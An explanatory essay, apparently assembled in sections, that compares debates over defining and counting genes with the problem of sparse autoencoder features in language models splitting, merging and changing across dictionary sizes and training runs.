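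Waters argues that DNA is special because the differences between the protein chains in a cell result from differences in the DNA the cell uses, rather than from the many other molecules involved. Griffiths and Stotz reply that DNA is rarely the only source of these differences in eukaryotes, because alternative splicing and RNA editing also help determine the sequence of the product.

This is a good objection to a general rule, but it doesn't make DNA just one factor among many. Splicing explains why the two forms of the antibody heavy chain differ, but the difference between a heavy chain and a digestive enzyme still comes mainly from the DNA that encodes them.

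Tudor Baetu draws nearly the opposite conclusion from splicing. Where a cell cuts and joins RNA depends on signals in the sequence itself, so biologists can describe a gene as a modular set of instructions in the DNA, even if different cells carry out different parts of it. Baetu's account matches how annotation software works, which is by looking for start signals, stop signals and splice sites. It also explains how researchers can compare genomes without knowing every gene product.

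The weakness is that a list of possible instructions does not show which ones a cell will follow. Griffiths and Stotz also point out that two genes in different organisms may share an ancestor and a function, yet only one may be recognisable by its structure. A definition based only on sequence could miss the other, although biologists have good reason to regard the two as the same gene.

Eva Neumann-Held goes furthest in the other direction, proposing that the gene is the whole process that leads to a particular polypeptide, including the DNA and the other molecules that act on it and on its RNA. RNA editing is the strongest argument for this view, because explaining the amino acid sequence of the brain receptor protein GluA2 requires including the enzyme that edits its RNA.

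The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is hard to say where such a process begins and ends, and that biologists do not use the word this way. Inheritance is also a problem, because parents pass on DNA, but the process that makes GluA2 has to happen anew in each brain.

In *The emergence of the postgenomic gene*, Bellazzi (2022) looks for a middle way. She keeps DNA as the material of the gene but argues that a gene emerges from it only when the cell expresses it. By "emerges" she means that we can use genes to explain things that a description of the DNA alone does not, and that genes remain stable when some of the underlying details change. On this account, genes can be real without having fixed boundaries in the sequence. The drawback is that a silent gene is not, strictly speaking, a gene. Sonic hedgehog would stop being a gene in any cell that had switched it off, even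 though that cell still copies it and passes it on when it divides.

Hans-Jörg Rheinberger and Staffan Müller-Wille question whether biologists need a precise definition of "gene". They argue that vagueness makes the word useful, because researchers in a new field can adapt it to their needs and still exchange results with other fields. If early geneticists had insisted on a precise definition, they would probably have chosen one that later discoveries overturned.

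But vagueness is harmless only when people can tell from context which concept is meant. Researchers who mapped a variant to FTO could easily go from saying "the difference lies in FTO" to saying "FTO causes the difference". Curators of a catalogue can be even less vague, because they must decide whether to list each sequence.

### Counting human genes today

Catalogues usually list about 20,000 protein-coding genes in the human genome, according to *Degradation Determinants Are Abundant in Human Noncanonical Proteins and Minor Annotated Isoforms* (2026). Gerstein and colleagues gave about 21,000 in 2007, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives about 23,000. These differences are small compared with the effects of the counting rules. The usual figure excludes genes for functional RNAs and counts a locus as one gene even if alternative splicing produces several proteins from it.

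It also leaves out most small open reading frames. Gene-finding programs have missed most of them because a short run of triplets between a start and a stop signal can easily occur by chance. Ribosome profiling, a method for finding where ribosomes are reading RNA, has since revealed thousands of short reading frames outside the standard list. Most have 100 triplets or fewer. Some lie in RNAs that biologists had classed as non-coding, and others lie inside known protein-coding sequences but in a different frame, like gene E inside gene D of phiX174.

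In 2022, the international TransCODE Consortium worked with GENCODE, a major reference catalogue of human genes, to produce a first catalogue of 7,264 such frames. It included only frames longer than 16 triplets that began with the usual start signal, AUG. Where several frames encoded nearly the same amino acids, it kept only the longest. Chothani, Ruiz-Orera and colleagues dropped these limits in *An expanded reference catalog of translated open reading frames for biomedical research* (2026), explaining that they were practical rather than biological.

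The new catalogue began with 42,239 reading frames pooled from nine studies. Removing duplicates and frames that matched no known RNA left 30,103. Removing another 1,744 that overlapped either a known protein-coding sequence in the same frame or a pseudogene (a copy of a gene that has lost its original function) left 28,359, nearly four times as many as in the old catalogue. The increase comes from new data and looser rules.

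Chothani and colleagues also selected a "primary set" of 10,127 frames with the best evidence of translation. They checked whether ribosomes kept to the proposed frame, read it along its whole length, and stopped at the stop signal. These frames score in the same range as standard protein-coding genes. Counting each of them as a gene would bring the human total to about 30,000, and counting the full catalogue would bring it to more than 48,000.

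GENCODE instead lists the frames separately from its protein-coding genes. Its annotators have reclassified 80 frames from the first catalogue as protein-coding, but 49 of these overlapped known coding sequences whose ends had been missing from the records.

This caution is reasonable because translation can matter even if the resulting protein does not. Chothani and colleagues note that a reading frame with only a start signal and a stop signal can regulate a gene. Fogle describes an older example, a mammalian messenger RNA that encodes a peptide of six amino acids followed by an enzyme. The peptide reduces production of the enzyme in certain tissues. The discoverers classed the peptide's reading frame as a regulatory element of the enzyme's gene, although both products come directly from translation. Fogle points out that they could instead have described the enzyme's coding sequence as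 an appendage of the peptide's reading frame. They gave the enzyme priority because they considered its function more important.

For other frames, researchers have looked for the proteins themselves. In *High-quality peptide evidence for annotating non-canonical open reading frames as human proteins* (2025), Deutsch, Kok and colleagues considered which frames to list as proteins. Bronisz and Godlewski, in *The Non-Coding RNA Journal Club* (2026), report that the team searched 95,520 sets of protein data and found peptides from about a quarter of the original 7,264 frames.

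Most of this evidence came from peptides that cells display on their surface for the immune system to inspect. Cells make these peptides by breaking down proteins, so a displayed peptide shows that translation occurred, but not that the protein lasted long enough to do anything. The team therefore coined the word "peptidein" for a small, protein-like product with no known function. Curators can use it to record the product without deciding whether its reading frame is a gene.

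Tests of function have given mixed results. *Comprehensive discovery and functional characterization of the noncanonical proteome* (2025) reports 8,945 previously unlisted peptides from stomach tissue and cell lines, and links 1,161 peptides to tumour cell growth. *Non-canonical microproteins as targets for shared-antigen cancer immunotherapy* (2026) describes an earlier screen in which researchers disrupted 553 non-standard regions and found 57 whose loss made cancer cells less viable. It adds that Schlesinger and colleagues later found narrower effects and little overlap with previous screens.

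Even a repeatable effect would not settle which gene concept applies to the region. Disrupting the region damages its DNA, its RNA and any protein it encodes, so if the cell dies, researchers cannot tell which of them it needed. The effect would be enough for the region to qualify as an instrumental gene. To count it as a protein-coding gene under Gerstein and colleagues' definition, researchers would also have to show that the protein has a function. They could change the start signal, as Jaschke and colleagues did in phiX174, and check whether the effect remains when the RNA is otherwise intact.

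## Changing the dictionary size changes the features

Different counting rules give different numbers of human genes. With an SAE, researchers choose the number of latents before training. If a language model has a definite set of features, a small dictionary should miss some of them, and a large enough one should find them all and have entries left over. Larger dictionaries do find more features, but they also split features that smaller ones had already found.

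### Feature splitting

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example from the 512-neuron layer that Anthropic decomposed. An SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data mostly in letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and an SAE with 16,384 had many more. The paper calls this feature splitting.

Of the three latents, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text. The latents also affected the model's predictions differently. The model's tokens usually keep neighbouring digits together, so a token with a single digit is rarely followed by another digit, and the digit latent promoted digits as the next token much less than the letter latent did.

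In 2023, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", so it was reasonable to hope that splitting would eventually stop. Similar features would have similar directions, and a small dictionary would cover a cluster of them with one latent. Small dictionaries would then summarise large ones, and the exact size would matter little. But their own results did not fit this picture neatly, because latents sometimes merged as well as split when the dictionary grew.

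### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only make finer distinctions. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The smallest had 768 latents, and each of the others had twice as many as the one before, up to 98,304. They also used two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a newer and larger model from Google, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

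An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so researchers can take a latent from one SAE and add it to another. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. Suppose a small SAE has a latent for "blue" but none for "square", and the activation for a blue square is (3, 4). The SAE returns (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. Adding a "square" latent from a larger SAE gives (3, 4) and removes the error. Adding a second "blue" latent instead gives (6, 0), and the error rises to 25.

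A latent that lowers the error in this way is novel, because it supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. The others, which Leask and colleagues call reconstruction latents, repeat information that the smaller SAE already had, so adding them requires removing their counterparts.

Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two decoder directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For GPT-2, they classed a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

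By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts have a similarity of about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.589 higher than at other times, compared with 0.293 higher for the larger SAE. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent.

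The smaller dictionary was incomplete. If the larger SAE had only made finer distinctions, adding its latents would have duplicated information and raised the error. No size in the study was clearly large enough, since going from 49,152 to 98,304 latents still reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14.

The figure of 657 is less certain than the conclusion, because Leask and colleagues chose the threshold after looking at the data and had to lower it to 0.4 for Gemma. But the fall in error was measured directly and doesn't depend on the exact threshold. Retraining an SAE at the same size also changes some latents, though only 6 per cent fell below the threshold, compared with 43 per cent when the size changed. A bigger limitation is that both models are small and the study included no very large SAEs like those Anthropic has trained on its commercial models.

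### Splitting latents into meta-latents

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if they were combinations. To look for the parts, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. It learned 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four of them, on average, to rebuild each direction. Some of the results are easy to read:

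| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | fame, science, outer space, German, electricity, an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Ireland, sports and their leagues, an initial R |
| Android operating system | operating systems, mobile phones, cities in California |

Leask and colleagues also checked the decompositions with the language model GPT-4o-mini. They gave it descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough match in topic would often have been enough.

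The meta-SAE explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decompositions leave out nearly half of what distinguishes the directions from one another. The missing part could include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. If it does, the list in the table describes such scientists in general more than Einstein in particular.

A direction can be written as a sum of other directions even if the network doesn't assemble it from them. Bricken and colleagues suggested that related features have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's predictions. A model could have a single feature for Einstein that overlaps with "scientist" for this reason, without ever computing it from "scientist". The meta-SAE is good evidence that many latents share structure, but weaker evidence about which units the network computes with.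 The parts it finds also depend on a dictionary size that researchers chose, so there is no special reason to consider them atomic.

### Why a combination can cost less than its parts

The sparsity penalty can favour latents for combinations of properties over latents for single properties, as the blue-square example showed. In Leask and colleagues' version, which has three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with one latent for each of the six properties needs two active latents per object, while a dictionary with one for each of the nine combinations needs only one.

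To compare the losses, suppose each colour and shape has its own direction of length 1, all six directions are at right angles to each other, and every activation is the sum of one colour direction and one shape direction. The six-latent SAE represents a blue square with a strength of 1 for "blue" and 1 for "square".

In the nine-latent SAE, the decoder direction for "blue square" is (blue + square)/√2, which also has length 1. The encoder adds the activation's projections onto "blue" and "square", subtracts 1, and multiplies by √2. For a blue square this gives √2 × (1 + 1 − 1) = √2. For a blue circle it gives √2 × (1 + 0 − 1) = 0. For a red circle the result is negative, so the SAE sets it to zero. The other eight latents work the same way.

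| Dictionary | Active latents | Reconstruction error | Sum of strengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six latents | 2 | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2λ |
| Nine latents | 1 | 0 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The nine-latent dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty because it represents each coloured shape with one active latent, while the six-latent dictionary needs two. This holds if the penalty counts active latents, and also if it sums their activations, because the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides. An SAE with only six latents cannot give each of the nine combinations its own latent, so the researcher's choice of size can determine whether colour and shape appear as separate units.

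Geneticists could describe Dscam1 by its 95 alternative exons or its 38,016 possible messengers, but they have a reason to prefer the exons because they know the cell selects them separately. The SAE's loss provides no comparable evidence for choosing between features that represent parts and features that represent combinations.

### Feature absorption

The penalty can also distort latents when one feature implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short". A different latent, for the word "short", activated instead.

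They then checked whether the model was getting the first letter from the "short" latent. Setting that latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the word's first letter. If they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent before setting it to zero, there was no longer a significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the information about the letter.

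Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss. Call "starts with S" the parent and "short" the child, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for full. The parent's latent has a strength of 1 − δ when the child is present, and the child's decoder direction includes δ times the parent to make up for it:

(1 − δ) × parent + (child + δ × parent) = parent + child

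The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the sum of the strengths is 2 − δ, so more absorption always lowers the penalty. In this proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer. If its length is fixed at 1, as it usually is, the sum becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

In a simulation with four known features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child. This is stronger evidence against treating features as stable units than the language-model examples, because the true features were known and the SAE had exactly the right number of latents.

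Chanin and colleagues tested several hundred language-model SAEs and found absorption in every one. It was more common in SAEs that were larger or had fewer active latents. They think they underestimated it because they counted only cases where the parent's latents did not activate at all and one other latent clearly took their place. All these tests used first letters, which may not be typical of the concepts in a language model.

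Ordinary splitting is less of a problem. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, and a researcher can easily use both. But a latent for "starts with S, except 'short' and some other words" is misleading, because someone who looks only at the texts that activate it will not see the exceptions.

### Smaller dictionaries and nested ones

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that small dictionaries have the opposite problem. If there are too few latents for all the features, a latent can reduce the reconstruction error by mixing in some of a related feature.

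Suppose that 30 per cent of activations contain only a parent feature, 10 per cent contain both parent and child, and the SAE has one latent. If the latent points exactly along the parent's direction, the average squared error is 0.10. If it includes about 0.3 of the child for every 1 of the parent, the error falls to 0.07. Minimising the error therefore favours a mixture over the parent's exact direction, even without a sparsity penalty.

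To look for this effect in language models, they added 64 latents to existing SAEs and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones learned, the old latents' directions should shift as they lost those parts. The shifts were much larger in small SAEs, but were still greater than expected by chance at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. Using a larger SAE therefore reduces this distortion but increases another.

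Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss instead. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Its main loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

Loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents. The main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, used m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

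This penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", and the directions for both features have length 1. On the word "short", the smallest dictionary has an error of 1 if the S latent is active, because it misses only the "short" direction. If the S latent is inactive, the dictionary misses both directions and the error is 2.

With about 40 latents active per token, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar SAE without nesting. The share of variance explained fell only from 72 to 70 per cent. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that such distortions come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental limits, and the evidence supports this conclusion for absorption.

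The evidence is weaker for combinations. A meta-SAE still explained 42 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions of a Matryoshka SAE, compared with 55 per cent without nesting. Researchers also tested a model trained only on chess, where they know which facts about the board to look for. Matryoshka SAEs found these facts no better than other SAEs did, though Bussmann and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to be a fair test.

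The inner dictionaries are also small SAEs, so mixing affects them more. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that adjusting the weight of each dictionary in the loss balanced the two problems better but removed neither. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee the same latents in every training run. With nesting, researchers no longer depend on one dictionary size, but they have to choose a list of sizes and a weight for each.

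### Testing latents as atomic units

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that researchers have measured the quality of SAEs without first saying what the latents are for. They propose that latents should form an "atomic interpretable unit" basis, a set of units that people can use to explain what a model does. Ideally, latents and concepts would match one to one, every latent would be used, and few would be active at once.

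This ideal assumes a suitable number of concepts for the layer. An SAE with fewer latents than that has to omit or merge concepts, and one with more has to duplicate concepts or leave latents unused. Zhang and Wang's framework makes the choice of size explicit, but they acknowledge that the right number depends on how fine an explanation one wants, and that nobody can yet confirm it for a real language model.

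They evaluated more than 600 SAEs, focusing on dominant latents, which account for the largest share of total latent strength. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and a language model then used the description to rank three texts by how strongly they activated that latent. The ranking was exactly right 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 per cent for the rest. Random ordering would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

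The gap is statistically significant but small, and about a third of the SAEs didn't show it, though Matryoshka SAEs did. A latent's share of the total strength doesn't measure its effect on the model's output, so Zhang and Wang go too far in calling the dominant latents the most important to the model's computation.

Zhang and Wang's evidence of duplication is more striking. In one SAE, a latent for "the" was active 316 times and a latent for possessives such as "whose" was active 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations usually made the same next word more likely, and the effects across prompts were very similar. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, where several latents add nearly the same thing to the activations in different contexts. An SAE can therefore have two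 latents for something the model's later layers respond to almost as one feature. But this is a single example, and in a wider sample only about a fifth of pairs with similar decoder directions were active in largely separate places.

### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits their task. They trained simple classifiers that used a single latent to recognise properties of a text, such as its language or whether a review was positive. Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with dictionary size. The pattern differed between datasets, and no single size was best for all of them.

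This approach fits a broader view in which features range from variables of the network's algorithm, such as colour and shape, through specific cases, such as the nine combinations of the two, to individual examples that the network has memorised. As a dictionary grows, its features may shift along this range from variables towards memorised examples.

Each kind of unit has its uses. Software testers often divide possible inputs into groups that a program should treat alike, then test one input from each group. If a network treats all blue squares alike, a "blue square" latent lets researchers test one blue square instead of all of them, even if the network computes colour and shape separately. Memorised examples can also be the right units when there is no rule to find, as with celebrities' birthdays.

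The risk is that the latents may miss new kinds of input. Suppose the training data for the nine-latent SAE had contained no green triangles, so that it learned only eight combinations. None of the eight latents would activate on the first green triangle, because each responds only to its own combination of colour and shape. A network that reads colour and shape separately could still handle the object, but a researcher watching the latents would see no sign of it.

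## Retraining with another random seed changes the features

Retraining an SAE with the same dictionary size, data and language model but a different random seed is a fairer test of uniqueness than changing the dictionary size. The seed is a number used to generate the SAE's starting weights, and it contains no information about the language model. If training finds one correct list of features, a new seed should change only the order of the latents.

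### Pairing the latents of two SAEs

Paulo and Belrose (2026) ran this test on several language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They first released the results in January 2025. Their most detailed experiment used Pythia-160M, a small model built for research. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one feedforward block, the part of a layer that contains its neurons. They used the same 8 billion tokens, in the same order, for every SAE.

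The order of latents is arbitrary, so they first had to match each latent in one SAE to a latent in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent a₁ has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to b₁ and 0.8 to b₂, while a₂ has 0.8 to b₁ and 0.1 to b₂. Pairing a₁ with its nearest neighbour, b₁, would leave a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for a total of 1.6.

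Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows, which determine when each latent is active. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner and a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

By this rule, two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30 per cent. Most pairs of latents on Pythia were either close matches or nearly unrelated, so a slightly different threshold would probably not change the conclusion.

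Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. The curve that best fitted this decline levelled off above zero.

Some latents without a close match in the other SAE were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description could predict where the latent was active with about 87 per cent accuracy. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features that appear in another run, although latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average.

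The overlap fell when they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose when they trained the SAEs for longer. Most of their SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest latents for each token and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising the sum of the strengths. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with the older penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. This probably helps explain why Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs were also smaller, saw only 6 per cent of latents change on retraining.

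Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss, which has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment can improve). The starting weights determine which one training reaches. They conclude that an SAE divides the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

### Consistency as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) responded in *Position* that low agreement is a problem to solve and that researchers should routinely measure agreement. If a latent appears in only one run, another laboratory cannot check a claim about it, and researchers have to describe latents again after every retraining. Methods that steer a model with a latent also assume that the latent is well defined.

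Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries with n latents each, it is

PW-MCC = (1/n) × max Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|

The sum runs over the pairs in a one-to-one pairing of the decoder directions, and the maximum is over all such pairings. A score of 1 means the dictionaries differ at most in the order, length and sign of their directions.

TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents scored about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. The rarest latents, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Paired latents with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated how alike their descriptions were, the pairs with the most similar directions scored 8.3 out of 10 and those with the least similar scored 1.7.

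The score is an average over pairs of latents, so 0.80 doesn't mean that the SAEs share 80 per cent of their latents. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, all of them would pass a threshold of 0.7. If three quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.35, the average would still be 0.80, but only 75 per cent would pass. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave each type of SAE its highest score, so 0.80 is closer to what careful training can achieve than to what a typical SAE achieves.

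They also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. A TopK SAE meets the spark condition if no two different lists of strengths, each with at most k active latents, produce the same activation. If two TopK SAEs meet this condition and perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations, their dictionaries must be the same except for order and scale.

These requirements are hard to meet, because SAEs for real language models don't reconstruct activations perfectly and the theorem requires k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents from the dictionary, counted in examples. In Song and colleagues' simulation, with 16 latents and 3 active at a time, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples. They used 50,000, but the TopK SAE still recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard SAE. So the theorem's conditions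 are sufficient but not necessary, and we can infer little from it about SAEs that don't meet them.

TopK SAEs were also more consistent than standard ones on Pythia, the opposite of what Paulo and Belrose found on GPT-2. The results may differ because the standard SAE in this experiment had many rarely active latents, which match poorly between runs.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Comparing two SAEs can't show whether a latent appears in half of all runs or in nearly all of them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. It took one SAE as a reference and counted, for each of its latents, how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The fraction of SAEs with a match is an estimate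 of the latent's reappearance probability, so a latent with a match in 76 of the 95 has an estimated probability of 0.8.

The mean probability was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Roughly half were what Gerasimov and colleagues call stable, with a probability of at least 0.95, and 8 to 10 per cent were what they call unstable, with a probability of at most 0.05.

It is tempting to compare the 0.75 with the 30 per cent for Llama. The arithmetic would allow it, since a mean of 0.75 implies that about 75 per cent of the reference SAE's latents had a match in any one other run. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways:

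| | Llama result (30 per cent) | GPT-2 result (0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the activations | a feedforward block | the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to |
| Number of latents | about 131,000 | 16,384 |
| What must match | encoder row and decoder direction | decoder direction only |
| Can two latents have the same partner? | no | yes |

The difference in pairing rules matters little, because both teams also tried the other rule and got nearly the same results. But neither paper separates the effects of the other differences, so we can't conclude from these results that GPT-2 has more stable features than Llama. The effect of dictionary size is also uncertain. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that making the dictionary four times larger reduced the share of stable features from 68 to 51 per cent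 in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, but raised it from 34 to 39 per cent in one layer of GPT-2.

Their results on architecture support Paulo and Belrose. In an SAE with the older penalty and about as many active latents as the TopK SAE, 81 per cent of latents were stable and almost none were unstable, compared with 52 and 10 per cent for TopK. But it explained only 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. Longer training did not remove the instability. The unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens.

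Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the unstable latents matter. These latents are active less often, so the researchers set four of them to zero for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction, while removing the stable ones made it much worse. Removing the stable latents also harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions more when they put the reconstruction back into the model.

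This is reassuring for anyone who uses a single SAE, because the part that changes from run to run contributes relatively little to the model's text predictions. However, the test measures average effects, so it could miss a few unstable latents that matter a great deal for particular texts.

Unstable and stable latents also respond to different things. A typical unstable latent responds to words that start with "wr", and a typical stable one to the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of the automatically written descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appears in 4 and 32 per cent respectively.

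Researchers who can do many training runs can avoid some of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents.

### The same plane with different directions

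An unstable latent rarely reappears in another run, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs lie in much the same subspace, the set of all points reachable by combining their directions. Two runs can share a subspace even if none of their latents point in the same direction.

Suppose one SAE has three decoder directions in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another SAE has the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Their cosine similarities are:

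| | 60° | 180° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 120° | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 240° | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two dictionaries span the same plane, but the best similarity for any direction is 0.5, so no latent has a match at a threshold of 0.7. PW-MCC, however, ignores the sign of the similarity, so it would pair each direction with its exact opposite and give the two dictionaries a perfect score of 1. That score would be misleading for an ordinary SAE. Its latents cannot have negative strengths, so a latent that pushes an activation one way cannot replace one that pushes it the other way.

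Both the unrotated and the rotated set can produce any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of at most two of their directions. To produce the point (1, 0), the unrotated set needs one direction at strength 1, while the rotated set needs two, at 60 and 300 degrees, each at strength 1. The rotated set has the same advantage at other points. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, these advantages cancel out, and the starting weights may determine which set the SAE learns. If the activations lie only at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the unrotated set is sparser, so the SAE is more likely to learn it.

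Gerasimov and colleagues checked this explanation in a simulation with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Those 20 were just as real as the others, since the researchers had used all 100 to generate the data.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The main dimensions of the unstable latents in one run accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs, as the explanation predicts. But these latents spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. Any two 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 132 dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results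 do not show that every unstable latent arises this way.

### When the data determine one answer

If several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, better training cannot reveal which is correct. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine one answer, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) applies this idea to SAEs.

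Let f(x) be the list of latent strengths, or code, that one trained SAE gives for an activation x, and let D be its dictionary. Let f′ and D′ be those of a second run. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, any two runs satisfy

‖f(x) − Π f′(x)‖ ≤ ε₁ for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂

Here Π reorders the latents of the second run and may flip their signs. The definition means little unless the errors ε₁ and ε₂ are small. It requires only that runs agree with each other, not that they find the features the language model uses.

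The definition covers both codes and dictionaries because agreement on the dictionary is not enough. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a construction that works even in two dimensions. Take a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and allow two active latents. The activation (1.4, 1.4) then has at least two perfect reconstructions:

1.4 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 1) = (1.4, 1.4)

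1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 1.4)

Two runs could learn the same dictionary and still activate entirely different latents on the same text, so a researcher would find different features present depending on which run they used.

To rule this out, mathematicians use the restricted isometry property. It requires that, for every code z with few active latents,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

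The squared length of the reconstructed vector must be close to the sum of the squared strengths, which it would equal if the active directions were at right angles. δ sets how far the two may differ.

In the example, subtracting one code from the other gives (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1), which has a squared length of 5.92. Both codes produce the same activation, so their difference produces the zero vector, and the condition fails for every δ below 1. If the condition holds with some δ below 1 for the combined latents of every pair of codes, a non-zero difference can't produce the zero vector, so two different codes can't produce the same activation.

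Checking this for every combination of latents is impossible in practice. With 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time, there are more than 10⁹⁶ possible sets. Nelson and colleagues therefore propose an approximate restricted isometry property, which requires the inequality to hold only for sets made up of the latents active in either of two activations that occur in the data. They prove that two SAEs are nearly identifiable if both have this property, reconstruct almost every activation well, and activate sufficiently varied combinations of latents. The result applies only to the kind of data on which the SAEs were trained.

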